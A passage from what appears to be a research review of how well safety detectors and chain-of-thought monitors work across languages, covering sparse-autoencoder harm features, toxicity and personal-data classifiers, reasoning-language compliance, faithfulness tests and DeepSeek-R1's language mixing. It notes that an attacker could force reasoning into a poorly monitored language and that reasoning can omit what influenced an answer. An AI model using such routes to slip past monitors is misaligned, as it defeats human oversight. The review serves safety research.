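This would matter most where harmfulness has its own direction in the new language. Oppong and colleagues, for example, found that most of the directions separating harmful from safe prompts in four African languages were nearly perpendicular to the English ones. A dictionary trained mostly on English might have few features along such directions. If the new language shares a direction with English, though, the dictionary has probably learned it. The dictionary might then help a classifier trained on English by discarding language-specific parts of the activation that would otherwise shift the score.

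*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained on English Wikipedia with ones trained on Wikipedia text in 21 languages. The researchers trained both sets for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using the same design and number of steps. They also tested two public collections, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope.

To measure how well the features distinguish languages, they computed a vector for each language, which is its average feature values minus the average for the other languages. They correlated every pair of these vectors and found the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, of the resulting matrix. The separability of N languages is then

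s = 1 − λ_max / N

Separability is zero if all the vectors lie along one line, and higher if they point in many directions. At every layer, it was lower for Llama Scope's features than for the model's own activations. The model therefore distinguishes between languages in ways that these features largely miss. The researchers suspect that this is due to Llama Scope's English-heavy training text and its design.

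Their own autoencoders suggest that the training language is not the main reason. The researchers used each autoencoder to make the model answer in a different language from the one in the prompt, by adding the target language's vector to the feature values. They measured how often the output was in the target language and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality:

| Model and layer | Measure | 21-language autoencoder | English-only autoencoder | Public autoencoder |
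|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | Target language | 54% | 52% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | COMET | 73.6 | 73.2 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Target language | 57% | 61% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | COMET | 73.3 | 71.6 | 2.7 |

The English-only autoencoders did almost as well as the multilingual ones, and on Llama they produced the target language slightly more often. The researchers' own autoencoders may have had too little training for the two kinds to diverge. The paper reports a total of 2.1 billion tokens, but the 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens it lists come to only about 123 million. Llama Scope failed almost completely, possibly because of its design or because the researchers fixed the steering strength for each model at a value that didn't suit Llama Scope.

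Steering is also an easy test for a dictionary. After changing the features, the researchers added the error e back, so the model could still use anything the dictionary had missed. A detector that reads only the features can't use that missing information, so an English dictionary could reduce a detector's performance more than these results suggest. Measuring the size of e separately in each language would be a more direct check and requires only unlabelled text.

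### Toxic text in five languages

Gallifant and colleagues tested whether a toxicity classifier trained on English works in German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. (Their text lists French instead of German, but their results are for German.) They report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If half the texts are toxic, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

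| Test language | Trained in that language | Trained in English | Translated text | Top 20 features shared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.969 | – | – | – |
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.886 | about 8 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.771 | about 7 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.708 | about 4 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.593 | about 2 |

The study describes the performance drop from training on English as 15–20%, but by these figures it ranges from 9% in Russian to 31% in Chinese. The instruction-tuned version of the model had nearly the same results, with English-trained classifiers scoring up to 0.024 higher. All five languages are high-resource, so the study doesn't show how such a detector would perform in Swahili or Amharic.

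The last column compares the 20 features that mattered most to a classifier trained on English with the 20 that mattered most to a classifier trained on the other language. The more features a language shared with English, the better the English classifier did on that language. The order was the same in both versions of the model, though with four languages this could be a coincidence. The lists overlap by 6–24%, whereas the lists of grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues compared across languages overlapped by up to 50% on the same scale. The two teams selected features differently, so the comparison is rough.

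The autoencoders' features keep the information needed to recognise toxic Chinese text, because a classifier trained on Chinese reached an F1 of 0.856 using them. The English classifier must therefore have used the wrong features or the wrong threshold. The AUROC for each language would show which, but F1 can't because it measures performance at a single threshold.

The paper describes its translation condition inconsistently, first as classifying texts after translating them into English and later as training on translated text. If the first description is right, translating German texts into English did not improve the English classifier's score, which was 0.708 with translation and 0.710 without. The obstacle would then be something other than the language. The German texts might differ in subject matter, the annotators might have had a different idea of what counts as toxic, or translation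 might have softened the insults. But the scores with and without translation differ by at most 0.003 in all eight comparisons across the two versions of the model, which is surprisingly close for an experiment that changed every input. The test should be repeated before anyone concludes much from these results.

The study's broader claim is that features work better than hidden states, its name for raw activations. In the text, Gallifant and colleagues give F1 ranges of 0.85–0.90 for features and 0.80–0.85 for activations. Their detailed results, averaged over the language pairs, show hardly any difference:

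| Model | Input | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Features | 0.759 | 0.794 | 0.766 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Raw activations | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | Features | 0.754 | 0.784 | 0.751 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | Raw activations | 0.755 | 0.770 | 0.755 |

The comparison also favored the features, because the feature classifier used every token in the text while the baseline used only the activation at the last token. A fairer baseline would average the activations over the whole text, and it might well beat the features. The results on this task agree more with Kantamneni and colleagues, who found no benefit from autoencoders in ordinary probing, than with the study's own summary.

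Gallifant and colleagues also tried keeping only the ten features whose average values differed most between toxic and non-toxic texts. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised F1 from 0.77 with the full dictionary to 0.79 at layer 31, but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.72 at layer 9. A detector with ten features would be much easier to audit in a new language, because a speaker of that language could look at what activates each one.

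### Personal data in English and Japanese

Goodfire reports a clearer advantage for features in the personal-data detector described earlier, which it built with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire trained the autoencoder on FineWeb, a large web collection, and on Japanese web text. The classifiers were almost certainly trained on Japanese too. Goodfire doesn't state which languages their training examples were in, but it tested them on a mixture of English and Japanese that it describes as coming from the same distribution as the training data. It also mentions a Japanese activation probe. The deployment therefore shows how detectors perform when they are trained on examples in both languages, and provides no evidence about transfer from English.

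The classifiers were trained on synthetic messages because real personal data was too sensitive. On mixed English and Japanese data, the feature classifiers found more of the personal data than classifiers trained on raw activations, and their lead was largest on real customer messages. Goodfire broke down the results by language only for synthetic data, where the feature classifiers did better in Japanese alone and in the mixture, but not in English alone.

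The Japanese and English results are hard to compare because Goodfire used a different setup only for Japanese. It used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B instead of the base version, a slightly different kind of autoencoder, and a dictionary 32 times the size of the activation instead of 8 times. Goodfire suggests that its small main dictionary may explain why features did better than in earlier research, since large dictionaries tend to split one concept into many narrow features. Gallifant and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries did worse. But features still did better than raw activations in Japanese with the larger dictionary, so size can't be the whole explanation.

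Goodfire calls Japanese a low-resource language for Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't officially support it. But Japanese is high-resource by the Common Crawl measure that Aziz and colleagues use, so success in Japanese is weak evidence that detectors work in languages with much less text. Personal data may also be unusually easy to detect across languages, because email addresses and phone numbers look similar in English and Japanese.

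DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire trained for the task, matched the feature classifiers when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens and beat them when covering half of those tokens was enough. Goodfire is reporting on its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the test because Rakuten's messages are private.

### Safety features and language identity

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) studied sparse-autoencoder features instead of building a detector. It covered every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in English, German, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian and Vietnamese. The researchers machine-translated 7,745 English questions about harmful uses of technology and labelled each model's answers as harmful or harmless.

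At each layer, they ranked the features at the prompt's final token by mutual information with the label, which measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about whether the answer will be harmful. The five highest-ranked features with higher values before harmful answers are the "harm features" for that language, and the five highest-ranked with higher values before harmless answers are the "harmless features". They used the same method to choose five features that identify each language.

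They compared these lists using two measures. Jaccard overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

With five features per list, one shared feature gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.11 and two give 0.25. But two different features can have nearly the same direction, and Jaccard overlap doesn't account for this. To calculate the second measure, decoder cosine, the researchers match each feature in A with the feature in B whose direction is most similar, then average the five cosine similarities. In the late layers of Qwen, the harm and language features for Hindi had a Jaccard overlap of 0.09 but a decoder cosine of 0.57, so most of the features were different but many pointed in similar directions.

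The decoder cosines in the late layers, where the features best predicted harmful answers, were:

| Model | Harm features and language features | Harm features in English and any other language | Most similar harm features in two other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.30 on average | at most 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Qwen | 0.34 on average | at most 0.25 | 0.68 (Arabic and Russian) |
| Gemma | 0.08–0.13 | at most 0.10 | 0.48 (Indonesian and Vietnamese) |

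Random directions in 3,584 dimensions would give a value of about 0.02. Harm and language are therefore closely tied in Llama and Qwen and largely separate in Gemma, though Gemma's values are still above chance.

Such a tie could shift the scores of a probe on raw activations. Suppose the directions of a harm feature and a Hindi feature have a cosine similarity of 0.57, and Hindi prompts activate the Hindi feature with a value of 10. A probe along the harm direction would then score every Hindi prompt 5.7 points higher, including harmless ones. The shift is the same for all of them, so a new threshold for Hindi prompts would fix it. A detector built on features could avoid the problem, because an encoder can give two features separate values even when their directions are similar.

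Differences between the autoencoders may partly explain the contrast between models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own for Llama and Qwen, mostly on the Pile, a largely English text collection, and on chat logs. For Gemma they used Gemma Scope, which has a different design and a smaller dictionary, and was trained on the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one. They tested their own autoencoders on held-out training text and on English Wikipedia, where the features accounted for 76% of the variation in Llama's activations and 87% in Qwen's. Neither test measures how well the features represent Hindi or Arabic.

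English was the most isolated of the eight languages in all three models, which seems to conflict with the success of English refusal directions in other languages. Comparing only the top five features for each language can't show whether these findings really conflict. If a model spreads a signal over 100 features of similar importance, two languages could have the same overall direction but entirely different top five features. A mostly English dictionary may also have many narrow features for English and only a few broad ones that the other languages share, which would make English look isolated even if the model treated all eight languages alike.

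The best layer for detecting harm may not be the best layer for transfer across languages. The features that predicted harmful answers were strongest in late layers, but languages shared the most features in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, languages also shared the most features in the late layers.

### Harmless answers that are not refusals

Upadhyaya and Sikdar's labels apply to the model's answers rather than the user's requests. They told three judge models to count an answer as safe if it was a refusal or if it was incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical. In a language the model handles badly, the answers labelled safe may therefore include many failed attempts to help.

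Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, show how common such failures can be. They gave ten models harmful requests with a web address that the models could choose to open. When a model opened the page and gave an answer that the main judge considered non-harmful, an automated audit checked whether the answer was really a refusal:

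| Request language | Refusals, 3–14B models | Failures, 3–14B models | Refusals, closed models | Failures, closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 24% | 91% | 6% |
| Chinese | 61% | 38% | 82% | 13% |
| Hindi | 48% | 50% | 92% | 5% |
| Swahili | 44% | 54% | 82% | 12% |
| Igbo | 27% | 71% | 66% | 28% |

The audit classified the remaining answers as at least partly harmful. In a separate test, the smaller models could summarise the goal of 99% of harmful requests in English but only 10–48% in the four lower-resource languages. This suggests that many of their non-harmful answers came from confusion. But nobody checked the audit's categories by hand, and a model may sometimes give a vague answer deliberately to withhold help.

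The smaller group includes Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied. If half of its harmless answers in Hindi were failures, a feature that activates whenever the model fails to understand a prompt would be active in half of the harmless group and hardly ever in the harmful one. It would rank high among the harmless features despite being unrelated to safety. If it were also closely related to the model's Hindi features, as it might be, some of the apparent link between safety and language would reflect a link between language and competence. The tasks differ too much to say how large this effect is.

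The same labels make the results of the study's interventions harder to interpret. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed five harm features while the models answered in Hindi, harmful answers fell from 27% to 8% in Llama, from 51% to 20% in Qwen and from 11% to 8% in Gemma. But 24% of Llama's answers and 21% of Qwen's were then less than fully fluent, compared with 5% of Gemma's. These less fluent answers could account for Llama's entire 19-point drop. In Qwen, they could account for at most 21 of the 31 points, so at least 10 points must have come from fluent answers.

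Interventions also changed the output language more in models whose harm and language features were more similar. In the most extreme case, Qwen largely stopped answering in Vietnamese after the researchers removed its Vietnamese harmless features and replaced its Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. When they repeated this with safety features that were nearly perpendicular to the language features, the model kept answering in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 2.4 points instead of 4. This is good evidence that the similarity between directions affects behaviour, whatever the harmless features represent.

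A detector trained on response labels would have the same weakness as the feature lists. It would learn to give low scores to harmful Hindi requests that the current model can't understand, and might keep missing them after an update improved the model's Hindi. Labelling the requests instead would avoid this. Researchers who want to predict responses could put failed answers in a third group and compare harmful answers only with refusals.

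## Tests of reasoning written in languages other than English

Chain-of-thought monitoring works in another language only if the model reasons in a language the monitor reads well, the written reasoning is faithful, and the monitor judges it as accurately as it would in English. The first condition is the easiest to check, because researchers can count the sentences a model writes in each language. Faithfulness is harder to measure, and comparing a monitor's accuracy across languages requires examples of the same misbehaviour in each one.

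### How often models reason in the user's language

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested eight open reasoning models from 2025, six of them distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and two from the Qwen3 family. They tried two ways of making a model reason in the language of the question. The first was to add an instruction in that language to the prompt, such as the German for "Please always think in German". The second was to write the opening sentence of the reasoning in that language and let the model continue.

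An automatic tool then identified the language of each sentence. Language compliance is the share of sentences in the language of the question. The table gives results for 250 multiple-choice knowledge questions per language, first with the instruction and then with the forced opening:

| Language | Compliance, R1-Qwen-32B | Accuracy, R1-Qwen-32B | Compliance, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
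| German | 87% → 97% | 70% → 71% | 1% → 89% | 74% → 64% |
| French | 5% → 97% | 73% → 75% | 1% → 94% | 72% → 64% |
| Chinese | 88% → 85% | 74% → 75% | 67% → 90% | 71% → 70% |
| Hindi | 19% → 80% | 53% → 52% | 0% → 76% | 70% → 54% |
| Bengali | 17% → 91% | 54% → 49% | 0% → 91% | 69% → 52% |
| Swahili | 40% → 94% | 38% → 35% | 2% → 96% | 48% → 24% |
| Yoruba | 20% → 94% | 28% → 25% | 7% → 91% | 42% → 20% |

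When the models did not follow the instruction, they mostly wrote in English. R1-Qwen-32B wrote 93% of its sentences in English when the question was in French. Qwen3-14B wrote at least 89% in English for questions in every language except Chinese. Some models also switched language partway through their reasoning.

Compliance depended heavily on the question type. With the instruction, R1-Qwen-32B wrote 97% of its sentences in French on primary-school maths problems, 5% on the knowledge questions and 1% on problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition. In Bengali, the figures were 78%, 17% and 1%. A developer who tested only easy maths would be misled about which language a monitor has to read.

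Qwen3-14B behaved differently again. When asked to write in Russian on the primary-school problems, it did so in 97% of its sentences. The figure was 81% for Chinese, but no more than 4% for any other non-English language. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the Russian result. The instructions were separate translations, so their exact wording may have affected the results.

When a model switches back to English, its reasoning is easier to check for a monitor that reads English best, but harder for a Bengali speaker. The switch is only a default, and anyone who can write the start of a model's reasoning, as users of open models can, can make the model do nearly all of it in Yoruba. An attacker might do this to avoid a monitor, but the model would often be less capable.

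### What forcing the language costs

Zhao and colleagues conclude that forcing models to reason in a particular language often reduces accuracy, but the effect varies greatly. On the knowledge questions, Qwen3-14B's average accuracy over the 14 non-English languages fell from 68% to 57%. R1-Qwen-32B's average fell by less than one point, while R1-Llama-70B's rose by about three points and Qwen3-32B's by about two. Accuracy in Yoruba fell in all eight models, by 2 to 22 points. Several models were already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so their accuracy in Yoruba had little room to fall.

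Accuracy fell much more on AIME. R1-Qwen-32B's average over ten non-English languages dropped from 41% to 25%, and the model solved none of the 60 problems when forced to reason in Swahili or Telugu.

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, separated two reasons why a model might do badly in a language other than English. In one condition, the question was in that language but the model reasoned in English, so low accuracy would point to trouble understanding the question. In the other, the model also had to reason in that language. The languages were Chinese, French, Japanese, Afrikaans, Thai, Latvian, Marathi, Telugu and Swahili.

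When reasoning in English, the larger R1-Qwen models did nearly as well on AIME questions in the high- and medium-resource languages as on English ones. When R1-Qwen-32B reasoned in the language of the question instead, its accuracy fell by an average of 28.8 percentage points, and in all nine languages it did no better than a 7-billion-parameter model working entirely in English. When the models reasoned in Marathi, Telugu or Swahili, accuracy was near zero at every model size. Even when they reasoned in English, their accuracy on questions in these three languages was well below the English baseline, so they also had trouble understanding the questions.

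The drop in performance from reasoning in a language other than English seems to depend on how long the reasoning is. On a set of general questions that needed a quarter to half as many tokens as AIME, models did about as well reasoning in high- and medium-resource languages as in English. R1-Qwen-32B did better on them in Chinese and French than in English.

Output limits probably contribute to the failures in Telugu. R1-Qwen-32B, which was limited to 32,768 tokens per answer, averaged 31,100 on AIME questions when it reasoned in Telugu and 10,700 when it reasoned in English about the same questions. An average that close to the limit means that at least 70% of the Telugu answers used more than 27,000 tokens. A monitor would have to read all of this text too. Some of the extra length comes from the tokenizer, which splits Telugu words into many pieces, and some from models that repeat themselves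 endlessly.

The two studies disagree about how well forcing works on hard problems. On AIME in French, Zhao and colleagues report that 19% of R1-Qwen-32B's sentences were in French after a forced opening. Barua and colleagues report that 95% of the same model's answers were at least 90% French. Mathematical notation may explain part of the gap. Barua and colleagues removed it before identifying the language, while Zhao's tool labelled only 66% of sentences as English even when the whole task was in English. But the tool also labelled 37% of the sentences after the French opening as English, which notation can't easily explain. Barua's method added translated system prompts to the forced opening, which may have made it more effective.

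How developers train a model also affects how much accuracy it loses when it reasons in languages other than English. Barua and colleagues gave several base models the same fine-tuning on English reasoning, then made them reason in other languages. On a test of school and competition maths, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on English and Chinese maths scored 21% in French and 40% in Chinese, while the ordinary version scored 67% and 76%. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 15% on AIME in Telugu after fine-tuning on 1,000 translated examples of reasoning, compared with 3% after fine-tuning on 20,000 English examples. Later models could therefore revert to English more or less strongly.

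### A legibility score that requires the prompt's language

Emmons and colleagues proposed a legibility score that gives 0 out of 4 to reasoning in a different language from the prompt and 2 to reasoning in a mixture of languages. The score makes no exception for widely read languages, so it would treat most reasoning that reverts to English as illegible.

The paper assumes that users check the reasoning themselves, without a translation tool, and treats an unexpected change of language as an anomaly that a monitor should flag. These choices are meant to set a strict baseline. The paper treats human readability as a lower bound on monitorability, since an AI monitor may understand text that the user can't.

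Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not suit tasks such as translation, where reasoning in another language can help, or models that mostly reason in one language whatever the prompt. They suggest that a later version could accept any high-resource language.

Zhao's results suggest that the problem of a dominant reasoning language is common. Qwen3-14B wrote about 95% of its sentences in English for most languages, so switching to English was its normal behaviour. A Bengali question with English reasoning would score close to 0, even though an English monitor could read nearly all of the reasoning. Fluent Yoruba reasoning about a Yoruba question could score 4, even if the only available monitor reads Yoruba badly. A developer who cares about both users and automated monitors would need to report legibility separately for each.

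For the same reason, the near-perfect legibility scores that Emmons and colleagues report for five models can't be assumed to apply when users write in other languages. The study's benchmarks, which include AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions, are published in English.

### Whether models answer consistently across languages

Before testing faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues asked whether a model gets the same questions right in different languages. Their measure of consistency for two languages is the number of questions answered correctly in both, divided by the number answered correctly in at least one. The measure depends strongly on accuracy. If a model's accuracies in the two languages are a and b, and its successes are statistically independent, the expected consistency is

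ab / (a + b − ab)

and the highest possible value is the lower accuracy divided by the higher one. For R1-Qwen-32B on the knowledge questions, with the instruction to reason in the language of the question, this gives:

| Language compared with English | Measured consistency | Expected if independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| German | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
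| Swahili | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Yoruba | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The model mostly answered the same questions correctly in English, German and Chinese. Its successes in Swahili and Yoruba were almost unrelated to its successes in English, as if it were largely guessing. It reasoned about the Swahili and Yoruba questions mostly in English, so it was probably misunderstanding them. A monitor that reads English could easily follow such reasoning, but the reasoning would be about a different question from the one the user asked.

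The researchers also gave R1-Qwen-14B primary-school maths problems in one language, each with the model's own earlier reasoning about the same problem in another, and asked for an answer straight away. Accuracy was 87% for Telugu problems with Chinese reasoning, but 40% for Chinese problems with Telugu reasoning. With Swahili reasoning, it was 26% for Swahili problems and 33% for English ones. The language of the problem affected accuracy somewhat, but much less than the reasoning did.

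Zhao and colleagues present this as evidence that the quality of reasoning differs between languages. It also shows that the answers depend on the written text, which is part of what faithfulness requires. But the text often contains the final answer, so the model may only be copying that answer.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A monitor can't detect a reason for misbehaviour that the model never writes down, however well it reads the language. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of reasoning that reveals misbehaviour and 5% of reasoning that doesn't. If the model reveals its misbehaviour in 80% of cases in English, the monitor's recall is

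0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

If the model reveals it in only 40% of cases in Hindi, recall falls to 41%, and even a monitor that caught every revealing case would reach only 43%. If the model reveals it as often in Swahili as in English, but the monitor catches only half of the revealing cases, recall is also 41%. A better monitor or a good translation could solve the problem in Swahili but would not help much in Hindi.

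To test faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues adapted two methods that Lanham and colleagues had used on English in 2023. They used 250 primary-school maths problems in each of 11 languages and forced the model to reason in the language of the problem. In the truncation test, they removed the first, middle or last third of the reasoning and asked for an answer. In the error test, they changed a number in the last sentence. If the model then gives the wrong number as its answer, the text has determined the answer. The shares of answers that matched the altered number were:

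| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 59% | 62% | 53% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 50% | 54% | 62% | 53% | 59% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 61% | 56% | 60% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 56% | 38% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 6% | 3% | 7% | 5% | 10% |

The study concludes that models rely more on written reasoning in languages other than English. That conclusion fits R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Qwen-32B well, but not R1-Qwen-7B or Qwen3-14B. In R1-Llama-70B, the lowest share is for Chinese. In the R1-Qwen models, the gap appears because the English share falls sharply as the models get larger, while the shares for Thai, Bengali and Swahili hardly change.

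A low share doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is unfaithful. A larger model may correct the last number because it contradicts the earlier steps, in which case the answer still depends on the text. The truncation test supports this reading. When the researchers removed the last third of the reasoning, R1-Qwen-32B lost 27% of its accuracy in English, which is within the range for the other languages (16% in Chinese, 25% in Bengali, 35% in German and 43% in Swahili).

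The Qwen3 models rarely copied the altered number in any language. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the problems in training. But a model that had memorized the answers should also answer correctly when its reasoning is truncated, and Qwen3-14B lost between 72% and 87% of its accuracy when the last third of the reasoning was missing. It seems more likely that these models checked the altered number against the earlier steps, or that truncation stopped them from giving a usable answer.

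Some of the Telugu results are misleading because of a low baseline. R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy in Telugu appeared to rise by 36 points when the researchers removed the first third of its reasoning. In the error test, accuracy hardly changed, although 40% of the answers matched the altered number. This is probably because many of the original runs reached their 8,192-token limit before the model gave an answer, while in the altered runs it had to answer directly. When the model received its complete Telugu reasoning and had to answer directly, its accuracy was 55%, compared with a baseline of about 18% in the truncation test. Measured against that 55%, removing the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by about 15 points, whereas the paper reports a 22-point gain.

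Primary-school problems are also a weak test because a capable model may be able to solve them without written reasoning. The researchers repeated the truncation test on AIME with R1-Qwen-7B. When they removed the last third of its reasoning, the model lost 76% of its accuracy in English, 80% in Chinese and 93% in German, compared with 51%, 36% and 45% on the easier problems. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' argument that models depend more on written reasoning when a task is hard. The model solved too few of the 60 problems to show whether English differs from the other languages.

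Even with a perfect result on these tests, a monitor could miss something that influenced the answer, because reasoning that affects the answer can still be incomplete. A model assessing a loan application in Swahili might write out the calculation that determines the amount, but not mention that it chose the interest rate because of the applicant's name. Changing a number in the calculation would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass the error test. A more relevant test adds a biasing cue to the prompt and, if the cue changes the answer, checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Researchers have studied such cues in English, and using the same cues in several languages would show whether models leave out their influence more often in some of them.

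### How well a model judges reasoning in another language

Zhao's experiments with moved reasoning give some indirect evidence about reading ability. In one version, the researchers translated R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning into English before giving it back to the model with problems in all 11 languages. If the model read Telugu much worse than English, translation should have helped it answer correctly. The paper reports that translation usually helped with Swahili and Telugu, but its detailed results support this only for Swahili. Average accuracy rose from 31% to 32% with Swahili reasoning and fell from 39% to 35% with Telugu reasoning. For the other eight non-English languages, it changed by about one point or less.

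The model found answers about equally well in the original reasoning and in English translations. Finding an answer is much easier than judging whether reasoning shows bad intent, because the answer is a number and looks the same or similar in most languages. To judge intent, a monitor may have to notice that a polite phrase is sarcastic or that a plan to "tidy up" a log file means deleting evidence.

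Barua and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a task closer to monitoring. It read 100 wrong answers to AIME problems per language in each condition and classified the main mistake in each answer as one of comprehension, concept, reasoning, calculation or output. It labeled 11.3% of mistakes as output errors, such as endless repetition, when the reasoning was in the language of the question, and 0.7% when the reasoning was in English.

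Native speakers checked 20 of the labels in each of Chinese, Telugu, French and Japanese, and the paper reports high agreement without giving a figure. Even if they had agreed with all 20 labels in a language, the true agreement rate could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. There was no matching check in English, so the result can't show whether Gemini judged Telugu as accurately as English.

Emmons and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge legibility and tested it on deliberately damaged reasoning. In one test, the reasoning switched to another random language every few words, and in another it was in a fictional language. The judge correctly gave much lower legibility scores in both cases. This shows that it can detect foreign text, but not that it can follow an argument in a foreign language.

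The choice of judge can matter even on English benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored Qwen3 235B's legibility at 97.3%, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored it at 93.6%. Flash's score was more than twice as far from 100%, though Emmons and colleagues see no substantial difference between the two judges.

Simpler judgements also go wrong in low-resource languages. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini only had to recognise refusals, but it made errors, mostly by counting answers as refusals. A CoT monitor with a similar bias would make a model look safer in those languages than it is.

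A direct test of a monitor's judgement would give it the same reasoning in every language, with and without misbehaviour, in translations checked by native speakers. Because the reasoning would be equally revealing in each language, a difference in recall could only come from the monitor or from remaining translation errors. The test should also compare false alarms, because a monitor that flags unfamiliar text as suspicious could have high recall in Swahili and still be useless. Researchers would need about 200 examples of misbehaviour per language to reliably detect a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, or fewer if they compared the monitor's verdicts on each example and its translation.

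## Observations of reasoning that mixes languages and scripts

A model can switch languages while reasoning, for example by starting in Chinese and finishing in English. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how R1-Zero, an experimental model, sometimes combined English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek treated this as a readability problem and changed the training for its next model, R1. How the mixing affects monitoring depends on who or what is reading and on whether the words keep their usual meanings.

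### How rewards for correct answers permit mixing

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning from a base model whose training text was mostly Chinese and English. It skipped the usual intermediate stage, in which a model learns to imitate good example answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. DeepSeek rewarded answers for having a correct result and for putting the reasoning and the result between the right markers, regardless of the reasoning's content or language.

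The training method compares each answer's reward, r_i, with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage, A_i, more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers mix languages, and 6 of those are correct, compared with 4 of the 8 single-language answers. If a correct answer earns one point, its advantage is 0.77, and a wrong answer's is −1.29. The mixed answers then have an average advantage of 0.26 and the others −0.26, so mixing becomes more common even though mixing itself earns no reward. If both kinds were correct equally often, their average advantages would be zero. Mixing could then become more or less common by chance, and the reward would not correct it.

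The method penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, but DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow a change in writing habits but couldn't prevent it.

### What a consistency reward trades away

For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

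language reward = words in the target language / all words

The language-consistency reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly worsened performance. DeepSeek tested its effect on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Maths scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores fell slightly. The full-size R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a maths competition, and R1-Zero scored 77.9%, but their training differed in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the reward's effect.

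The formula suggests that the language reward suppresses mixing most strongly on questions the model always gets right. If a correct result earns one point, a correct answer entirely in the target language earns 2 in total, a correct answer with 90% of its words in that language earns 1.9, and a wrong answer entirely in that language earns 1. Correctness therefore dominates when some answers are right and others wrong. When all 16 are right, only language differs, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference. If half the answers are 100% in the target language and half are 98%, their advantages are 1 and −1, the same gap as between right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. The reward should have less influence on questions the model only sometimes solves, where the reasoning may be more useful to a monitor.

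The reward also counts words regardless of their meaning. A Chinese chain of thought loses a little for writing Cauchy's name in Latin letters, which few readers would mind, while a chain of English words used in senses no reader knows would get the full score.

*DeepSeek-R1* still lists language mixing among the model's limitations. DeepSeek optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and warns that the model may reason and even respond in English when the query is in neither language.

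### How often models switch

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between Chinese and English on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems that they used in both languages. They ignored mathematical notation, which looks the same in either. With Chinese prompts, the results were:

| Model | Last main stage of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
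|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Example answers and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Example answers and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
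| R1 | Rewards for correct answers and consistency | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

With English prompts, none of these models switched languages on more than 0.6% of problems, so mixing would have caused few problems for an English-only monitor on the English half of the test.

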